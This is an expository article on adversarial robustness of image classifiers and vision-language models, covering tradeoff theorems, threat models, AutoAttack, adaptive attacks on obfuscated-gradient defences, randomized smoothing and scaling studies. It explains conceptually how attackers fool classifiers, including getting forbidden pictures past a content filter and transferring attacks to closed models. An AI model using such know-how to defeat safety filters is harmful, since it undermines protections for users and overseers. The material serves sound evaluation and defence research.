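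A small shift in the boundary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose two classes on a line follow normal distributions around −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 1, and the second class is twice as common. The Bayes boundary is at −0.347. The best boundary against an attacker who can move each input by up to 0.1 is at −0.385, and using it instead lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points. The loss is small because inputs near the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

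Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as one about linear classifiers, but its bound of 19δ applies to every classifier. The two results are instead compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let the budget shrink, while Tsipras and colleagues make the budget large enough to reverse every weak feature. If the budget in their example were 0.003 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still be right 99.7% of the time under attack.

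The new theorem has little bearing on photographs at the usual budgets, because it gives no numerical bound for them and assumes that the probability of each class changes smoothly across the boundary. With finite data, the guarantee also requires a very large number of examples, at least about 10¹⁵ in ten dimensions with a budget of 0.1.

### Which claims conflict?

Most of these theorems are compatible, because they concern different distributions, perturbation limits or types of classifier. Researchers do disagree about photographs. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the most accurate classifier must use fragile features, whereas Yang, Raghunathan, Nakkiran and their colleagues think that an accurate and robust classifier exists but current methods fail to find it.

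The two main experiments on training-set size seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training began to give lower accuracy than standard training as they added data, while Raghunathan and colleagues found that this gap shrank as they added data on CIFAR-10. Both could be right if adversarial training improves accuracy with very little data, reduces it with a moderate amount and reduces it less with more. Neither experiment had enough data to show whether the gap eventually reaches zero.

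The main argument that a classifier could become robust without losing accuracy comes from human vision. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people classify images accurately and that adversarial perturbations are meant to be too small for people to notice. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks also use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier could match people and still be less accurate than the best ordinary network.

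The argument from human vision also assumes that perturbations within the budget never change the correct label. The estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that this is not quite true of CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarial training at that budget may therefore teach a network some wrong labels, which could reduce its clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues don't settle the question either. They show that fragile patterns in photographs predict the label, but not that these patterns provide information that robust features lack. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, only the weak features can correct the reliable feature's mistakes, so a classifier that ignores them must lose accuracy. But if the robust features of a photograph are enough to identify the object, a classifier with enough data and capacity could ignore the fragile ones without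 losing accuracy.

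## How should a classifier that must resist attack be built and tested?

A classifier that must resist attack should learn from worst-case perturbations, and its testers should attack it with full knowledge of how it works. Adversarial training with large models and a lot of data has the best record, but the most robust models on the main public benchmark still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of attacked ImageNet photographs. If a proof matters more than high accuracy, taking a majority vote among the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image can guarantee that small changes to the image won't alter the result.

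### Stating what the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust has no definite meaning unless it specifies what the attacker can do. Researchers call this specification a threat model. It covers the attacker's goal (any wrong answer or a particular one), the attacker's knowledge (the whole network or only its answers) and the changes the attacker may make to the input. Most benchmarks limit these changes to a maximum size, measured by a chosen norm.

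A threat model should also include the number of attempts the attacker gets, because robust accuracy is an average over images the attacker did not choose. Suppose a filter has a robust accuracy of 75%, and someone wants to get any one of ten forbidden pictures past it. If the filter's failures on the ten pictures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 94%.

Tests that allow only small changes to an image leave out many real attackers. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that people who post forbidden pictures, for example, only need viewers to recognise the content. The researchers therefore tested 36 image classifiers with visible changes of any size, made without access to the classifiers' weights or gradients. The changes included coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, blurring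 and similar damage, and artistic renderings of the same objects. Even with the heaviest patterns, six people shown the pictures chose the right object from ten options more than 93% of the time.

The same researchers trained three networks further on pictures with these patterns. This made the networks robust to new arrangements of the shapes but not to new colours. A defence against one kind of change may fail against a similar kind, so testers need to try every kind the threat model permits.

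### Why averages are the wrong test

Test accuracy averages over ordinary images, and a random-noise test averages over directions of change to the image. An attacker chooses the direction to cause an error, so neither average measures how well a classifier resists attack.

Taking more random samples would not fix a noise test. Suppose someone had tried a billion random perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image every second since the Big Bang, each five times as long as the smallest successful attack. They would probably not have found a mistake, according to the formula of Sutton and colleagues for a flat boundary. An attack that follows the network's gradient can find one in a few steps.

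A worst-case test therefore has to search for mistakes, and its result is only as reliable as the search.

### A standard attack, then one designed for the defence

Researchers used to choose their own attacks and settings when testing a new defence, which made the results hard to compare and often too favourable. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) replaced these choices with a fixed procedure called AutoAttack. They report that for all but one of the models they tested, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed, often by more than 10 percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench and says researchers have tested it on more than 50 models.

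AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two follow the gradients of different loss functions and adjust their own step sizes, a third looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a fourth uses trial and error instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. The variety matters because a defence that blocks one kind of search may not block another.

Reznik and colleagues report results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks under AutoAttack and under a single strong attack, projected gradient descent with 100 steps. All results use the same 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 4/255.

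| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the single attack | Clean accuracy | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 63.9% | 79.7% | 197 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 74.7% | 87 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 71.0% | 45 |

The single attack overstated robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points. These networks all use adversarial training, which leaves their gradients informative. A standard attack can overstate the robustness of other defences by far more.

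Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the image. The network behind the rounding step may be just as fragile as before, and an attacker who knows about the step can work around it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were unhelpful to attackers. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

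An adaptive attack takes account of every part of the defence, including any detector, input processing or randomness, so nobody can design it before seeing the defence. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict RobustBench mainly to defences for which a standard attack is likely to be reliable. They leave out classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, give randomised answers, or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Such a defence may still work, but its designers need to test it with an adaptive attack.

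A tester can catch some bad evaluations without inventing a new attack. If the attacker is allowed to change a picture enough to turn it into any other, robust accuracy must fall to roughly zero. If accuracy levels off well above zero as the allowed change grows, the attack is failing. An attack that uses the network's gradients should do at least as well as one that uses only its outputs, and adding search steps should not make an attack weaker.

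A test report should include the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended model, as Bunzel recommends, so that readers can tell how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

### A vote that comes with a proof

An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a certificate gives a lower one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived a certificate that works for a network of any design, because it needs only the network's answers. The method has four steps:

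1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Let the network classify all the copies, and return the class with the most votes.
3. From the vote, calculate a cautious lower estimate p of the probability that the network gives this class to a noisy copy.
4. If p is greater than one half, certify that no perturbation with an L2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the winning class.

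As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.58, slightly more than the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

The proof uses the same geometry as the half-space example. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, all its noisy copies shift with it, and some of them may cross into regions where the network gives a different answer. The winner loses votes fastest if a flat boundary lies at right angles to the shift. In that worst case, its share of the votes falls from p to

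> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which reaches one half when the length of δ is σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other shape of boundary, the winner keeps at least as many votes.

This is why noise can support a proof even though it is a poor way to search for mistakes. The network may misclassify images in a region very close to the original image but so small that noisy copies almost never land in it. Such a region makes the network vulnerable but hardly affects the vote over noisy copies. The certificate therefore applies only to the vote and does not protect a system that uses the network's single answer.

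The cautious estimate p depends on how many copies there are and how many of them agree. The table gives the radius for σ = 0.25 when the certificate has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

| Votes for the winning class | Cautious estimate p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 990 of 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.49 |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.95, and ten times as many copies would raise that limit only to about 1.09. More noise increases the radius for the same vote, but it also hides more of the picture, so the network makes more mistakes and the votes become less one-sided. Developers usually train the network on noisy images to reduce these mistakes.

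The certificate is for the L2 norm, and it is weak against an L∞ threat model. On CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 0.58 covers L∞ changes of at most about 2.7 brightness steps. On ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than half a step. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations shorter than 0.5, which is about a third of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over a photograph.

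The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the radius, and rotations and visible patches can be that large. It also means only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. For example, the MNIST classifier that kept its certified answers after people had begun to see a different digit had a valid certificate of the same general kind, though not one based on noise.

### How large must a smooth network be?

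A network is easier to protect if its output changes slowly as the input moves. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance the input moves. If L is 1 and a network's output is 0.5 above the threshold for changing its answer, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the answer.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small network cannot be this smooth if it also fits its training data too closely. For n training examples in d dimensions and a network with N parameters, they showed that L must be at least roughly

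> √(nd/N),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples, but a smooth fit takes about d times as many.

The theorem has four main assumptions. The inputs come from a distribution in which measure concentrates, or from a mixture of a few such distributions, and have a typical length of about 1. The labels contain some randomness that can't be predicted from the inputs. The network fits the training labels more closely than it could without memorising some of this randomness. The network's weights are not enormous, and small changes to them change its output only slightly.

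The proof compares the number of functions a network can represent with the chance that a given one fits the noise. In a concentrated distribution, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the probability that it matches n random labels even slightly is only about e^(−nd/L²). A network with N parameters can represent only about e^N noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to be likely to fit the noise, N must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

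For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, nd is about 154 million, which is similar to the size of the larger robust networks. For ImageNet it is about 193 billion, roughly a thousand times the size of Swin-L. These figures probably overstate the requirement, because photographs vary mainly in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. The theorem applies only to networks that memorise noisy labels. It shows that a smaller network that does so can't be smooth, but not that a larger one will be.

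Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, meaning whether a low loss on attacked training examples leads to a low loss on attacked new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied the connection for numerical labels and squared error. Let σ² now be the variance of the random part of the labels, R the average squared error on the training data without an attack, and ε the budget. The loss on attacked new examples then exceeds the loss on attacked training examples by at least

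> σ² − (√R + Lε)².

If labels contain random noise with variance σ², no function can have a mean squared error below σ² on new examples, because this noise can't be predicted. But a network can memorise the noise in its training data and reach a lower error there, R. Suppose the network is smooth enough that an attack of size ε moves its output on the training data by at most Lε. If σ² is 0.25, R is 0.04, L is 1 and ε is 0.1, the loss under attack is at most 0.09 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data. The network can therefore seem robust on its training data but do badly under attack on new images, so a defender has to measure robustness on new images.

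More and colleagues then asked whether analysing losses under attack gives a different lower limit on L. When they considered all functions with a given L together, the limit grew with the number of examples as n^(1/d), as in an earlier result by Wu and colleagues that holds for any bounded distribution. In 3,072 dimensions, going from one example to 50,000 raises this limit by only about 0.35%. When they considered only functions with a low loss, the limit also depended on the attacker's budget. The stronger bound of Bubeck and Sellke therefore depends heavily on its assumption about the distribution, and researchers have not shown that photographs satisfy that assumption.

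### Larger networks and synthetic images

Experiments give more direct guidance on size. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the loss of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks depends on the network, the number of training images and their quality. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million synthetic ones at each of several levels of quality. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters and fitted the formula

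> loss = A/N^α + B/n^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks with more images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Better synthetic images reduce both B and E.

With good synthetic images, it is most efficient to increase the network and the training set at about the same rate. A hundred times as much computing would support a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. With poor images, a larger share of the additional computing should go into the network.

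The plan worked at the sizes they could test. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same amount of training, their network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, some of them repeated, and reached 73.71%. Another network reached 71.7% using synthetic images alone. This supports the view that a shortage of examples limits robustness, although the image generators had learned from real photographs.

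More scale alone seemed unlikely to make classifiers fully robust. They estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations even with perfect synthetic images. That is up to a billion times the computing used for their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

To find out why there was a ceiling, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong. An image counted as valid if one person confidently gave the original label or if at least two of the four labellers gave it. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network, and some invalid images no longer showed anything clear. When the researchers removed the 727 images from the benchmark, the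 network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Assuming the three people would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the study was small and the labellers were not independent of the project. The attack also targeted the network, so a perfect attack on human vision might lower their accuracy further.

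Training data and network size also affect resistance to visible changes. Across the 36 classifiers that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, having ten times as many training images was associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and having a network ten times larger with a rate about 13.4 points lower. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so each figure may partly reflect the other factor. The most resistant classifier, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of attacks. Its training images were carefully selected, and competing classifiers with about 155 times as much data did no better. These attacks did not search for the worst small perturbation, so the results do not show that scale alone would make an ordinary network safe under AutoAttack.

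### Robust image classifiers in 2026

Progress on the standard benchmark since 2024 has been modest. Bartoldson and colleagues' network led the public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, but Bunzel's survey of July 2026 includes a more robust model. The table gives the survey's best model for each dataset and budget, and the average for all the robust models.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Mean robust accuracy |
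|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 53.44% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 46.69% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 32.12% |

The four best models all use MeanSparse, a method that Amini and colleagues published in 2024. It modifies a network after adversarial training by replacing activations close to their average with that average, so that small disturbances have less effect. MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about 1.6 points. Flattening small changes could also make gradients less informative, so it is especially important to test the method with adaptive attacks.

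The newest model in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024, so better results may exist outside the leaderboard. The ImageNet figure is also easy to misread, because the attack budget is half that used for CIFAR-10 and the model misclassifies about a fifth of the photographs even without an attack.

### Models that connect images and text

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, are still vulnerable to tiny changes, as the 2025 tests on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision showed. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked classifiers built on CLIP's image encoder. On 400-by-400-pixel pictures, an average change of 0.06 to 0.2 of a brightness step, depending on the dataset, was enough for 90% of attacks to succeed. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so an attacker who had to send a file would probably need a somewhat larger change.

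Adversarial training helped these classifiers far less than it helped a standard network. For photographs of food at this resolution, it multiplied the length of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier by about 1.5 for CLIP and 5.7 for ResNet-50. This is probably because the CLIP encoder was frozen, so training could adjust only the small classifier on top. If an encoder turns a tiny change in a picture into a large change in its output, the layers above it can probably do little to correct for it.

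*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger gain from a defence based on learned prompts. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 12.27% with the best earlier method to 68.93% with the new one. The result needs an independent check because the defence was trained on perturbations of only 1/255 and tested with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Both of these follow gradients, so the test left out the attack best able to reveal a defence whose gradients don't help an attacker.

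None of these tests covers the largest commercial models of 2026. Their owners don't publish the weights, which makes attacks harder but doesn't make the models more robust. Outside attackers can't compute gradients directly, but they can still build adversarial examples on other models and transfer them, or find them through repeated queries.

### What each explanation would have a designer do

The explanations of adversarial examples suggest different designs, and researchers have tried most of them.

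| Explanation | Design choice | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Networks rely on useful but fragile patterns | Adversarial training | The best record on standard benchmarks, with a loss of clean accuracy |
| Training has too few examples | More images, real or synthetic | Higher robust accuracy, with diminishing returns |
| Errors in noise imply mistakes nearby | Training on noise and voting over noisy copies | Proofs for small L2 changes, at a high computing cost |
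| High dimension makes attacks easier | Smaller input images | More change per pixel needed, but lower clean accuracy |
| Attacks leave the data manifold | Cleaning each input before classification | Attackers defeated prominent defences of this kind |
| Networks respond almost linearly | Less linear units | Resistant networks that fit their training data poorly |
| Features interfere in superposition | More room for each feature | Success in small artificial networks, mixed results in image classifiers |
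| Class regions spread too widely | Training that shrinks the regions | A correlation across existing networks, but no direct test |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared several defences on the same networks. The next table gives the size of change that was enough for 90% of successful attacks against ResNet-50 on food photographs. The values are average changes (root mean squares) in brightness steps, calculated from their results.

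| Defence | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Removing noise from the input | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 4.53 | 1.92 |

Cleaning the input made little difference, and compression seemed to make the larger photographs slightly easier to attack. An attack designed around the cleaning step could only lower these figures. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of three datasets and four resolutions.

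Reducing the resolution is a doubtful defence on its own. It forced attackers to change each pixel more, but it also made the classifiers less accurate because they had less detail to work with. It makes most sense where the task doesn't need fine detail, since extra pixels then help the classifier little and give an attacker more to work with.

Directly controlling the class regions remains the least tested idea in the table. Salvatore and colleagues found the same correlation on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but correlations can't show whether shrinking the regions would itself make a network robust.

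The success of larger networks fits three explanations and doesn't favour any of them. More parameters allow a smoother fit under the law of Bubeck and Sellke, leave more room for features that would otherwise interfere with one another, and let a network represent a more complex rule. In the comparison of four ImageNet networks, the two largest were the most robust, but they also differed from the smallest in design and training. A designer can use the extra capacity without knowing why it helps, provided that the final tests are as strong as the attacks the classifier will face.
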